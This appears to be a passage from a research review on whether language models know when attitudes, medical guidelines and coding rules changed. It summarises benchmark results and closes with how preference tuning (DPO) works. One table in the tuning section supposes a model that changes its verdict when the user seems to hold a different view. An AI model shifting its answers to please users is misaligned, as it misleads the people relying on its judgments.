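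A model can predict a change in attitudes correctly even if its predictions for both years are closest to the same survey. For example, approval of army rule in Bangladesh rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. A model that predicted 30% for 1996 and 62% for 2018 would have the size of the rise right, although both predictions would be closer to the 2018 figure. The size and direction of the predicted change are therefore better evidence of whether a model has missed the change.

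Saha and colleagues measured direction by comparing the pattern of gaps in the running totals. For Bangladesh, the actual gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points. A model whose running totals rose by 3, 8 and 8 points would get the direction almost exactly right but predict only a quarter of the change. The tested models often made this kind of error. For very strong changes, their median direction score was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but they predicted less than half of the change. For moderate changes, the median score was only 0.21 to 0.50.

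The models also predicted noticeable change in 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, so they don't simply treat every culture as fixed. A careful forecaster with patchy information would make both mistakes. Someone unsure how much opinion had moved would guess near the usual amount, which is too low for the countries that changed most and too high for those that didn't change at all. The results show that the models have little information about particular changes.

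Llama-3.3-70B's errors on a question about the importance of religion differed by country. It predicted too little change in the United States, none in Australia, too much in South Korea and change in the wrong direction in India.

### What naming the year adds

Saha and colleagues found that naming a year made almost no difference, on average, to how closely models' answers matched that year's survey. If a model had stored different attitudes for different years, naming the year should have brought its answers closer. Naming the year improved between 20% and 44% of predictions, depending on the model and on whether the year was the older or the newer one, and made a similar share worse. Many predictions didn't change.

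In pairs with very strong change, naming the older year did reduce the error in all six models, by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. Naming the newer year gave no reliable benefit even in these pairs. For comparison, rewording Llama's instructions without changing the survey question moved its predictions by an average of 0.06 to 0.07.

For stable and moderate pairs, using a model's undated answer for both years was more accurate than using its dated predictions. For strong and very strong changes, the dated predictions did better. They were right for both years in 10% to 20% of the very strong cases, while repeating the undated answer was never right for both. The models therefore have some knowledge of how attitudes changed, but on most questions, including the year in the prompt makes their predictions less accurate.

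A date helped much more in the test on Vietnam's redrawn provinces, but that change was official and took effect on a single day. Nobody announces a change in attitudes to army rule, and few documents from 1996 give the percentage of Bangladeshis who supported it. A model would have to infer the figure from scattered evidence or have learned it from the survey reports.

Saha and colleagues grouped the strong and very strong changes in attitudes by topic. The models predicted the right direction for 94% of the changes about family, but only about half of those about democracy, social inequality or work, where they often predicted no change. Democracy was among their best topics when opinion was stable, so a lack of information about the subject doesn't explain their poor predictions of change there.

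Region made a similar difference. In the World Values Survey data, the models were 71% to 73% accurate on stable opinion in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. When opinion had changed a lot, they were right about both years in 35% of pairs from Western countries, but only 16% from the Middle East and North Africa and 19% from sub-Saharan Africa.

### Default periods

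Most people who ask a chatbot about a norm don't name a year. In that case, the model's default period is the one whose attitudes its answer most resembles. This period can differ from the year the answer's verb tenses imply or the year the model gives when asked.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) measured four models' default periods for 40 countries. They used ten World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality, trust, national pride and the importance of God, and combined the answers into two scores for each country. One score runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The two scores place each country on a map, and repeated surveys between 1999 and 2023 show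 how its position changed.

The models estimated the answers to the same questions, so their estimates could be placed on the same map. When the prompt named only the country, the estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest surveyed position. That is fairly accurate, given that the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

To find the default period, the researchers took the 36 countries where attitudes had changed noticeably and looked for the survey closest to each undated answer. The table gives the results and two measures of change, which are explained below.

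| Model | Latest survey is the closest | Average years behind the latest survey | Share of change predicted | Gain from the correct order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.58 | 0.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.085 |

These lags are less striking than they look, because a model can match a survey earlier than the latest one but never a later one, so any random error in its answers makes it look behind. Given the survey dates, a model that matched surveys at random would pick the latest about 30% of the time and be roughly eight years behind on average. Gemini and Qwen clearly did better than random matching. Claude's result is hard to distinguish from it, since the margin of error on Claude's lag runs from 4.9 to 9.3 years, which includes eight.

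Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had reported a more reassuring result. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, and found that the models matched the latest wave best. They suggest this is because recent text is more plentiful online and the people who rate answers during tuning hold present-day opinions, but they didn't test either explanation. They also compared only five to eight countries per model, selected for how well the model matched them in the latest wave, which favours that wave.

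The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over all 36 countries, the latest survey was the closest for every model, as Liu and colleagues had found. But Claude's average distance was only slightly smaller for the latest survey (0.180) than for the one before (0.184). The latest survey can also be the closest on average while many countries match an older one.

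The pattern is even weaker for individual questions. In ChronoCulture, the newest survey was the closest match to an undated answer in 46% to 48% of cases. Where only two surveys existed, Llama's answer matched the newer one 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. *SocioBench* (2025), which tested models on older and newer rounds of the International Social Survey Programme, likewise found only small differences in accuracy and no consistent advantage for either.

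A model's default answers may therefore not all reflect the same period, even for a single country. Its answer about abortion could resemble a recent survey while its answer about trust in government resembles one from twenty years earlier.

### Knowing a country's history or following a trend

Most of the countries that Daryani and colleagues studied moved towards secular and self-expression values. A model could therefore predict the direction of change in most of them by applying this liberal trend everywhere, without any information about a particular country. The models got the broad direction right for 83% to 92% of the countries that moved, so the researchers needed a way to tell whether the models had information about each country's change or only applied the general trend.

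They split each country's path into steps from one survey to the next and compared the direction of each real step with that of the model's step for the same years. The score is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Then they shuffled the model's steps, so that they compared, for example, its prediction for 2005 to 2012 with the real change from 2012 to 2017.

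Suppose a country first becomes more secular but no more tolerant, and later becomes more tolerant but no more secular. On the map, it moves straight up and then straight to the right. A model that tracks this history predicts the same two steps and scores 1 for each. If the researchers swap its steps, both scores fall to 0. A model that follows only the general trend predicts a diagonal step each time and scores 0.71 for each, both before and after the swap. Shuffling the steps keeps the trend and removes only the match between each change and its date.

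The real models kept most of their success after the shuffling. Gemini's average score was 0.40 in the right order and 0.28 when shuffled, the largest difference of the four. Claude's difference was smaller and barely distinguishable from zero, and GPT's and Qwen's were not distinguishable from zero. Qwen predicted a larger share of the change than any other model in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, but its score was the same in either order. It seems to have followed the trend further than the others without capturing when each country moved.

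The test has little data for many countries, because those surveyed three times have only two steps to swap. In the 14 countries surveyed four times, Claude and GPT also did clearly better with the steps in the right order, but Qwen still didn't. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini still did clearly better. The test can also miss real knowledge, because it compares only the direction of change, not its size. If a country moved the same way in both periods but much faster in the second, a model whose answers reflected this would score no better with its steps in the right order than with them swapped.

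Countries where attitudes reversed direction are a harder test for a model that follows the trend. Daryani and colleagues identified six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that made 24 chances to predict a reversal. In seven, the model's predictions turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. But two steps in random directions would form a turn that sharp a third of the time, or about eight times in 24, so the number of sharp turns alone isn't evidence that the models knew about the reversals.

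The researchers therefore also required a model's answers to shift by at least half as much as real attitudes did around the turn. Four cases passed: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe also turned at the right moment, but shifted by only 19% of the real change. Qwen's answers did not turn sharply in any of the six.

When someone asks whether an attitude is outdated, a model that follows the trend does the most harm if the trend has reversed. It would describe the older view as fading when that view was coming back, and would probably be right often enough about other countries to seem reliable.

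### What surveys and stated percentages can miss

Attitudes are only part of what makes a norm. A question about whether homosexuality is justifiable comes close to asking about a norm, but a country's position on the map also depends on how happy people say they are, which isn't a question about norms. Surveys also mostly measure respondents' own views, and less often what they expect others to do or disapprove of. On Bicchieri's account, those expectations sustain social norms. National percentages can hide opposite changes in different groups, and neither study could test for changes after its last survey.

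Neither study examined why opinion changed. A model that gave both Bangladeshi figures correctly would have shown knowledge of opinion at each date, even if it could not explain why support for army rule rose.

Both studies relied on percentages that the model wrote out, and the way researchers obtain these figures affects the result. The older method was to read off the probability that a model assigned to each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed the weakness of this method by telling models how often a biased coin came up heads and asking them to simulate a toss. The models assigned very inaccurate probabilities to heads and tails but could write down the right percentages. Written percentages were also closer to the real answers on opinion surveys. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in newer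 general-purpose models.

But what a model reports about a group may differ from how it answers as a member of that group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from a given country. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model was most likely to choose was not the one to which it gave the highest percentage in writing. A chatbot could therefore report the attitudes of 2018 correctly and still express those of an earlier period when a user asks for its opinion.

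Written percentages can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the same study, Mongolia ranked second out of 66 countries and regions in how closely one model matched its answers, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so guessing an even spread came close. This can't explain much of the accuracy in ChronoCulture, where such guesses got both years right in at most 11% of stable pairs and in no pairs with very strong change.

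The percentages may also understate what a model knows, because both studies had the models return only numbers. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may have stored a country's history without being able to use it when a prompt only adds a year. Reasoning before answering helped in the Vietnamese test, and researchers could try it here by having a model describe Bangladeshi politics in 1996 and in 2018 before estimating how many people supported army rule. If its estimates improved, that would mean the model had known the history but had not connected it with people's opinions.

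## Whether models apply revised medical guidelines and coding rules

Public attitudes change without an announcement, but professions write down many of their norms. When a medical society revises a guideline or a software team retires a function, it publishes the new rule with a date and often explains the change. A tester can then compare a model's answer with both versions of the rule without estimating what a whole population thought. Such a test covers only what an authority prescribes. Doctors may follow an old guideline for years after it is replaced, as parents in Melbourne kept withholding peanut, and a model that correctly described what those doctors do would fail the test.

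A test's answer key can also go out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on current American cancer guidelines and then gave it questions from an older benchmark. On liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. For the most common type of lung cancer, the guideline had changed a great deal, and the benchmark counted up-to-date answers as mistakes. The model's score there fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, even though its accuracy at assigning lung cancers to their current stages rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a newer test.

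### Questions that name a guideline and a year

Guan, Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) by naming a guideline and its year in every question. To build their test, TempoMed-Bench, they collected more than 20,000 papers from a public archive of medical research and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 series. They then used one model to find places where the old and new versions gave different advice about the same patients and the same decision, and another to reject any pair that didn't match closely. Each of the 721 remaining differences became a multiple-choice question.

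One of the questions describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she did not have obesity, because doctors diagnosed it from body mass index alone, starting at 25. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors also consider waist size or body fat, and she has "clinical obesity". The model can choose either of these answers, two plausible ones that match neither guideline, or "I do not know".

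The table gives results for four of the models when the question named the newer guideline. Some answers were invalid because they didn't clearly pick an option.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Neither | Doesn't know | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
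| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose wrong advice, it picked the outdated option about five times as often as the other two wrong options combined. A model guessing at random would have picked it half as often as the other two. The difference may partly be because a language model invented the other two options, which could make them easier to reject than advice a medical society once recommended.

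All the models did worse on more recent guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping sharply at their training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text, which fits the scarcity of recent text found in other tests. But this can't explain why the models still answered questions correctly about guidelines published after their cutoffs, since they could not have memorized those guidelines.

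The scores fit two explanations. The models may have learned the evidence before any guideline adopted it. The American advice to feed infants peanut early came two years after the LEAP trial, so a model with a 2016 cutoff could have worked out much of that advice from the trial's results, which would be close to understanding the reasons for it. A less impressive explanation is that the newer advice often looks like the better answer. In a published sample question about radiotherapy safety checklists, the current answer is the longest and most thorough of the four, and someone who had never heard of the guideline might well choose it.

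### The current rule without the one it replaced

To test whether models knew the older rules, Guan and colleagues kept the patient and the options the same and changed only the year, which changed the guideline that applied. For the Korean woman, changing 2024 to 2022 reverses the correct answer. The models' accuracy on the older guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. In a separate run, GPT-5 got 79.7% of the current questions and 37.7% of the older ones right, while GPT-4.1 got 78.1% and 27.4%.

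Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidelines during training, but a model might instead have stored the older rule and failed to use it. For instance, most of the models that had learned Vietnam's new provinces still gave the old ones unless the question prompted them. The medical models made the opposite mistake, giving the new rule when asked for the old one. A description of a sick patient may lead a chatbot to recommend the best care it has learned, regardless of the year in the question, especially if the current option looks thorough.

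A doctor who qualified last year may never have learned the 2022 rule and still treat patients well. Not knowing the old rule therefore doesn't show that a model merely repeats the new one. But it does limit what the model can mean by "outdated", because calling diagnosis by body mass index alone outdated implies knowing that doctors used to diagnose that way. A model that treats the 2024 rule as already in force in 2022 has the right verdict for today but doesn't know when the rule changed. If it reviewed the woman's old medical records, it might wrongly conclude that her doctor missed a diagnosis that the guideline ruled out at the time.

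In another test, the researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked the model whether it agreed with the old recommendation, and separately with the new one, according to the latest guideline at that time. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new in about the right year for only 3.6% of the pairs, apparently two out of 55. For 12.7%, it accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one in every year, and for 78.2% its answers followed no recognisable pattern.

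These figures probably make GPT-5 look worse than it is. Each pair required 54 answers. If a model answered each one correctly 95% of the time and made its mistakes at random, it would get all 54 right for only about 6% of the pairs. The ideal pattern also requires the model to accept the old recommendation as far back as 2000, although the earliest superseded guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001. An accurate model would not accept a recommendation for years before the guideline existed. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models have trouble with older rules, because each result depends on a single answer.

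### What search adds

A chatbot that can search doesn't need to have either guideline in its training data. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to two biomedical research systems that can look up papers, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| Model | Tools | Correct on current guidelines | Correct on older guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
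| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The tools raised every score on older guidelines, but only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved much, and it still got nearly half of those questions wrong. On current guidelines, two of the four combinations of model and tools scored slightly lower than the model alone.

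In one failure that Guan and colleagues published, the model had to answer a question about follow-up care under a Spanish guideline for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. It found the guideline but still answered incorrectly. The researchers blame conflicting information from the other documents it found, which included a 2023 guideline from one of the organisations behind the Spanish one. Another possible cause is that the model didn't see the follow-up schedule. The search log's entry for the correct guideline contains the abstract, which describes how experts wrote the document but doesn't include a schedule.

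Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how much web search and the right document each help models follow revised medical advice. They wrote 630 patient cases about advice that BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Seven of Google's Gemini models wrote treatment or testing plans in their own words, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans. Without help, the models followed the revised advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and putting the revised entry in the prompt added 15.0.

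When the researchers instead put the superseded entry in the prompt, every model scored well below its unaided result. The models must have abandoned some current advice they would otherwise have given. They may have treated the old page as an instruction, so this doesn't prove that they didn't know why the advice had changed. But it does mean that a search can make an answer more outdated as well as less. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or bring up older sources.

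### Recognising a revision and incorporating all of it

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, put the relevant evidence in the prompt, so their models didn't have to find it. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, covers 1,709 revised recommendations from 275 guideline series, which they selected from the collection behind TempoMed-Bench. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and must write an updated recommendation.

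Zeng and colleagues compared 14 models in the full-evidence condition. They used GPT-5 to grade whether each answer recognised the revision (reflected the general direction of the change), was clinically correct under the new guideline, and fully incorporated the revision (included every clinically important part).

A Spanish guideline on rectal cancer illustrates the difference. When doctors can find no tumour after treatment with drugs or radiation, they may monitor the patient closely instead of operating. The 2021 guideline reserved this approach for clinical trials and a few selected patients. Under the 2025 version, doctors should offer it to patients whose tumour has disappeared on thorough examination. An answer that recommended "offering watchful waiting after initial treatment" would reflect this revision but leave out which patients qualify.

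| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. The gap was about 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, and between 26 and 37 points for the models with downloadable weights. MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, also had this gap. Larger versions of the same model usually scored higher, but the gap did not shrink reliably with size.

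The researchers studied Qwen3-4B's answers in more detail. When a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. When a guideline had simply withdrawn a recommendation, it fully incorporated 72.0%. Withdrawals may be easier because the model only has to drop the old advice, not reproduce new advice. However, each of these types included only about 75 revisions, and the differences across all twelve types were not statistically significant.

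### Whether the gap shows repetition

Qwen3-4B gave incomplete answers 41.5% of the time but retained outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Outdated advice can therefore account for at most about one in seven of the incomplete answers. This gives little support to the idea that models can report that a rule has changed but keep repeating the old one. The other common faults included missing details, missing conditions, the wrong group of patients and a recommendation that was too strong or too weak.

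Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers when the new guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and in about 10% when it had widened or narrowed the group of patients. The rate was lower for newly added recommendations (3.0%), as expected, since there was usually little old advice to keep.

The task also encouraged omissions, because Zeng and colleagues told the models to answer directly and concisely but counted an answer as incomplete if it lacked any clinically important part of the revision. Qwen3-4B did worse when the new recommendation was longer, as one would expect if it left things out when shortening the text. Many incomplete answers were still clinically correct. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to fully incorporate 22.1% of revisions, but only 8.4% of its answers were clinically incorrect, so at least three-fifths of its incomplete answers agreed with the new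 guideline.

Still, some omissions matter a great deal to patients. Two physicians checked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They found that 92.3% recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were also clinically incorrect. The researchers oversampled the types of revision they particularly wanted to check, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, and many of the guidelines came from other specialties. But their judgments on full incorporation agreed with GPT-5's in 85.3% of cases, and GPT-5 graded more leniently than they did.

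Doctors leave things out too. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 patient cases without AI, and only 50.5% of the plans followed the reference advice. Most of the others omitted a test, a treatment or a safety check but proposed nothing dangerous. The scores aren't comparable with ChronoEvo's, because the task differed and more than half of the cases concerned hospital or specialist care, which these doctors don't usually provide. But such omissions don't show that the doctors merely repeat what they read in medical school.

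Zeng and colleagues tested one explanation for the gap by telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. These are the errors that most resemble repetition of the old rule. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation hardly changed, at 59.3% compared with 58.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from mistakes in reading, selecting and applying the new text.

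The high recognition scores are also weak evidence of knowledge. In the full-evidence condition, the prompt included the old recommendation, the new evidence, and an instruction to update the recommendation using that evidence. Even a model that had never learned anything about rectal cancer might recognise the revision by copying the main point of the new passage.

A better test of whether the model understands the reasons for the new rule would describe a patient close to its limits, such as one whose rectal tumour has shrunk a great deal but is still visible. A model that has learned only that the guideline now favours watchful waiting might suggest it here, while one that understands why the guideline requires the tumour to have disappeared would recognise that this patient doesn't qualify. The model should be able to explain this briefly, so the test would not penalise concise answers.

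### Deprecated functions in code

Programmers also have rules about which practices are outdated. They build much of their software from libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. Maintainers who want to phase out a function usually mark it as deprecated. *@deprecated*, a documentation page for the programming language Mojo, explains that such a function "still works today" but that its developers plan to remove it. The notice gives programmers time to switch.

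Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, give an example from PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning. To break a table of numbers `A` into simpler parts, a programmer used to write:

`torch.svd(A)`

PyTorch's maintainers have deprecated this function and want programmers to write:

`torch.linalg.svd(A)`

The old function still works today, so programmers don't have to follow the new rule yet. Once the maintainers remove the function, calling it will stop the program. Replacing the name isn't always enough, because the new function may expect different inputs or behave differently.

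Early language models often used deprecated functions. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's function calls in one test were deprecated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rates for the models in that test ranged from 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but training text still contains years of code written before the rules changed.

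A test that only checks whether code runs can miss the use of deprecated functions, since they still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore used two scores on tasks solvable with either a current or a deprecated function. The lenient score accepted any working solution, while the strict score rejected those with deprecated functions. With one method, which gave the model a memory to draw on, 74.4% of solutions passed the lenient test but only 45.1% passed the strict one. The gap was smallest, at about four percentage points, when the model was given documentation for the right version of the library.

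A single piece of code is also weak evidence of what a model knows. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had a model complete the same unfinished program five times. The program needed to check whether an object was close to its target. One completion used the deprecated function `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions. Anyone who saw only the `torch.norm` completion would have concluded that the model didn't know the function was deprecated.

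Liu and colleagues also trained three small models to stop using deprecated functions. This was much harder for functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff. One likely reason is that the training text showed those functions in normal use and contained no warning against them. For functions deprecated earlier, the model could have learned both the old usage and the rule against it.

### Telling a model that a function has changed

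Ashik and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts the code a model learned from. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023 and tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97. The researchers asked each model for a short working example of the updated function. Some prompts included only a brief note about the change, such as an instruction to use `numpy.histogram` because `scipy.histogram` was gone. Others also included the full documentation.

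They measured how often the code made any attempt to use the update, and then how often that code ran.

| What the model received | Code that tried to use the update | Share of that code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| A note about the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| The note and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

With only the note, the models were especially bad at switching from a deprecated function to its replacement. They tried to use the replacement in about 59% of cases on average, and CodeLlama-13B did so in only 16%. Documentation raised the average to about 95%. The researchers then had the models reason before writing code and check afterwards that it did not contain the old function, and the models failed to adopt the replacement in only 3 of 495 attempts.

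So even these older models nearly always stopped using a deprecated function when given good documentation and an explicit reminder. They may already have known many of the replacements, since Ashik and colleagues report that 27 of the 45 cases involved functions that existed before December 2023. But this again shows that a model may be able to use a new function even if it uses the old one by default.

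Models had more trouble with modified functions. A typical modification kept the function's name but changed one of its inputs, and models often used the function with its old inputs. When models had documentation, their attempts to use these updates produced code that ran only 58.2% of the time. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict more with what a model has learned. Similarly, outdated guideline content persisted more often when a revision adjusted a recommendation than when it added one.

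Across all three types of change, the models rarely repeated the old practice outright once they had documentation and checked their work. They ignored the update completely in 195 of 2,970 attempts. In about 32 of these they used only the old function, and in another 24 they mixed old and new. In 82 cases, they left out what the update required. In 781 attempts, they tried to use the update but the code didn't run, and nearly half of those failures came from syntax errors and other mistakes unrelated to the change.

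These proportions resemble ChronoEvo's. In both studies, most failures were omissions or ordinary errors, and models repeated the old rule unchanged in relatively few cases. But both studies supplied the new rule in the prompt, so they can't show how often a model repeats an old rule when the user doesn't mention the change, which is how most people use a chatbot.

### Asking about a rule and watching what the model does

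A model might call `torch.svd` deprecated when asked and then use it in its next program. To detect this, a tester would have to ask whether the function is deprecated, then give the model a task where it could use the function, without mentioning the rule. No published test seems to do both.

The closest study is *That's Deprecated!* (2025). In its coding experiments, a model first solves a problem in Python. The researchers then tell the model that a function or operator in its solution is deprecated, have it solve the problem again and check whether it still uses it. They also look for traces of the conflict inside the models. But this design supplies the rule, so it doesn't test whether the model already knows it. The researchers also base the notice on whatever the model wrote, so the notice need not be true. A model that obeyed any notice would therefore look up to date, even when a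 programmer who knew the language well might have good reason to ignore it.

A direct test could ask about `torch.svd` in one conversation and set the programming task in a new one, so that the question didn't serve as a reminder. It would have to repeat the task many times, because the same model can choose different functions on different attempts. Old forum posts would be a good source of tasks. *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?* uses questions from the programming site Stack Overflow that people originally answered with now-obsolete libraries. The wording of such questions may make a model more likely to give the old answer.

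| Answer about `torch.svd` | Mostly writes the new function | Mostly writes the old function |
|---|---|---|
| "It is deprecated" | The model states the rule and follows it | The model has stored the rule but doesn't apply it |
| "It is still recommended" | The model has picked up the new habit from recent code without learning the rule | The model's knowledge is out of date in both respects |

A model that states the rule and follows it could still have learned to do both by repetition. The tester could check whether it understands the reason for the rule by changing the version of the library. Some projects have to stay on an old version, perhaps because other software depends on it. If the replacement doesn't exist in that version, the deprecated function is the right choice, and a model that always writes the newest function will produce a program that doesn't run. Ashik and colleagues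 cite a 2025 benchmark, GitChameleon 2.0, in which the best models wrote working code for a specified version only 48% to 51% of the time.

The same method would work in medicine. A tester could ask a model whether diagnosing obesity from body mass index alone is outdated in Korea. In a new conversation, the tester could give it the 45-year-old woman's test results and ask for a diagnosis without naming a guideline or a year. A third conversation could present the same results in a record from 2022 and ask whether her doctor made a mistake. A model that has learned when the guideline changed should diagnose her in the second conversation and, in the third, answer that her doctor correctly followed the guideline in force in 2022.

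## What supervised and preference tuning change

Most of the models in these tests were chatbots, so their answers about outdated practices may come from supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning as well as from their original training text. The tuning examples are a tiny share of the training text, but developers choose them, so they can strongly affect a model's answers about a norm.

### Four effects that look alike

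Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the advice to delay giving infants peanut is outdated. Tuning may have brought out a norm that the base model had learned but didn't usually apply. It may have changed only how the model expresses the norm, for example by turning a blunt verdict into a polite one. It may have added a norm that the base model lacked, perhaps because the guidelines changed after its cutoff. Or it may have taught the model to say whatever raters approve of, which here happened to be the current advice.

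Someone who sees only the chatbot's answer can't distinguish these effects, but a researcher who also has the base model could compare the two.

| Effect of tuning | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Brings out a norm | Favours early feeding after some prompts, such as the heading of a recent guideline, but not by default | Favours early feeding by default |
| Changes the expression | Already favours early feeding by default | Gives the same verdict in another tone or with more caveats |
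| Adds a norm | Doesn't favour early feeding after any prompt | Favours early feeding, unless developers leave out the relevant tuning examples |
| Rewards approval | May favour either | Changes its verdict when the user seems to hold a different view |

A researcher who can't elicit the norm from the base model may not have tried the right prompt. Repeating the tuning without the relevant examples is a better test of whether tuning added the norm. Van Adrichem and colleagues altered tuning examples in this way to show that a model learns during supervised fine-tuning which year to state.

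Getting an opinion out of a base model is also hard. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three base models answered multiple-choice survey questions by picking the first option at least 94.9% of the time. They hadn't yet learned the answer format, so their choices revealed nothing about their values, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A fairer test would give a base model the opening of a parenting article and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two kinds of advice.

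Tuning can bring out facts that a base model has learned but rarely states. Luo and colleagues found that the base version of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, recalled 2.9% of the historical events before its cutoff, while the tuned version recalled 34.5%. The tuning examples probably described few of those events, so the base model must already have learned most of what the tuned version recalled. A base model that rarely gives the current advice on peanuts may likewise have learned it.

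This is usually what developers want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

### What one preference teaches

The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of answers to the same question. A rater has preferred one answer, *a*, and rejected the other, *b*. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss over all pairs:

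loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(*a*) ÷ P₀(*a*)) − ln(P(*b*) ÷ P₀(*b*))])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(*a*), P(*b*) | The probabilities that the model in training assigns to the two answers, given the question |
| P₀(*a*), P₀(*b*) | The probabilities that the reference model assigns to them. This is a fixed copy from before preference tuning, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning |
| ln(P ÷ P₀) | How far training has changed an answer's probability: positive if the answer has become more likely, negative if less |
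| β | How strongly training ties the model to the reference model |
| σ | A function that turns any number *z* into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) |

The formula comes from an older two-step procedure. Developers first train a reward model, a program that scores answers to predict raters' choices. They then train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

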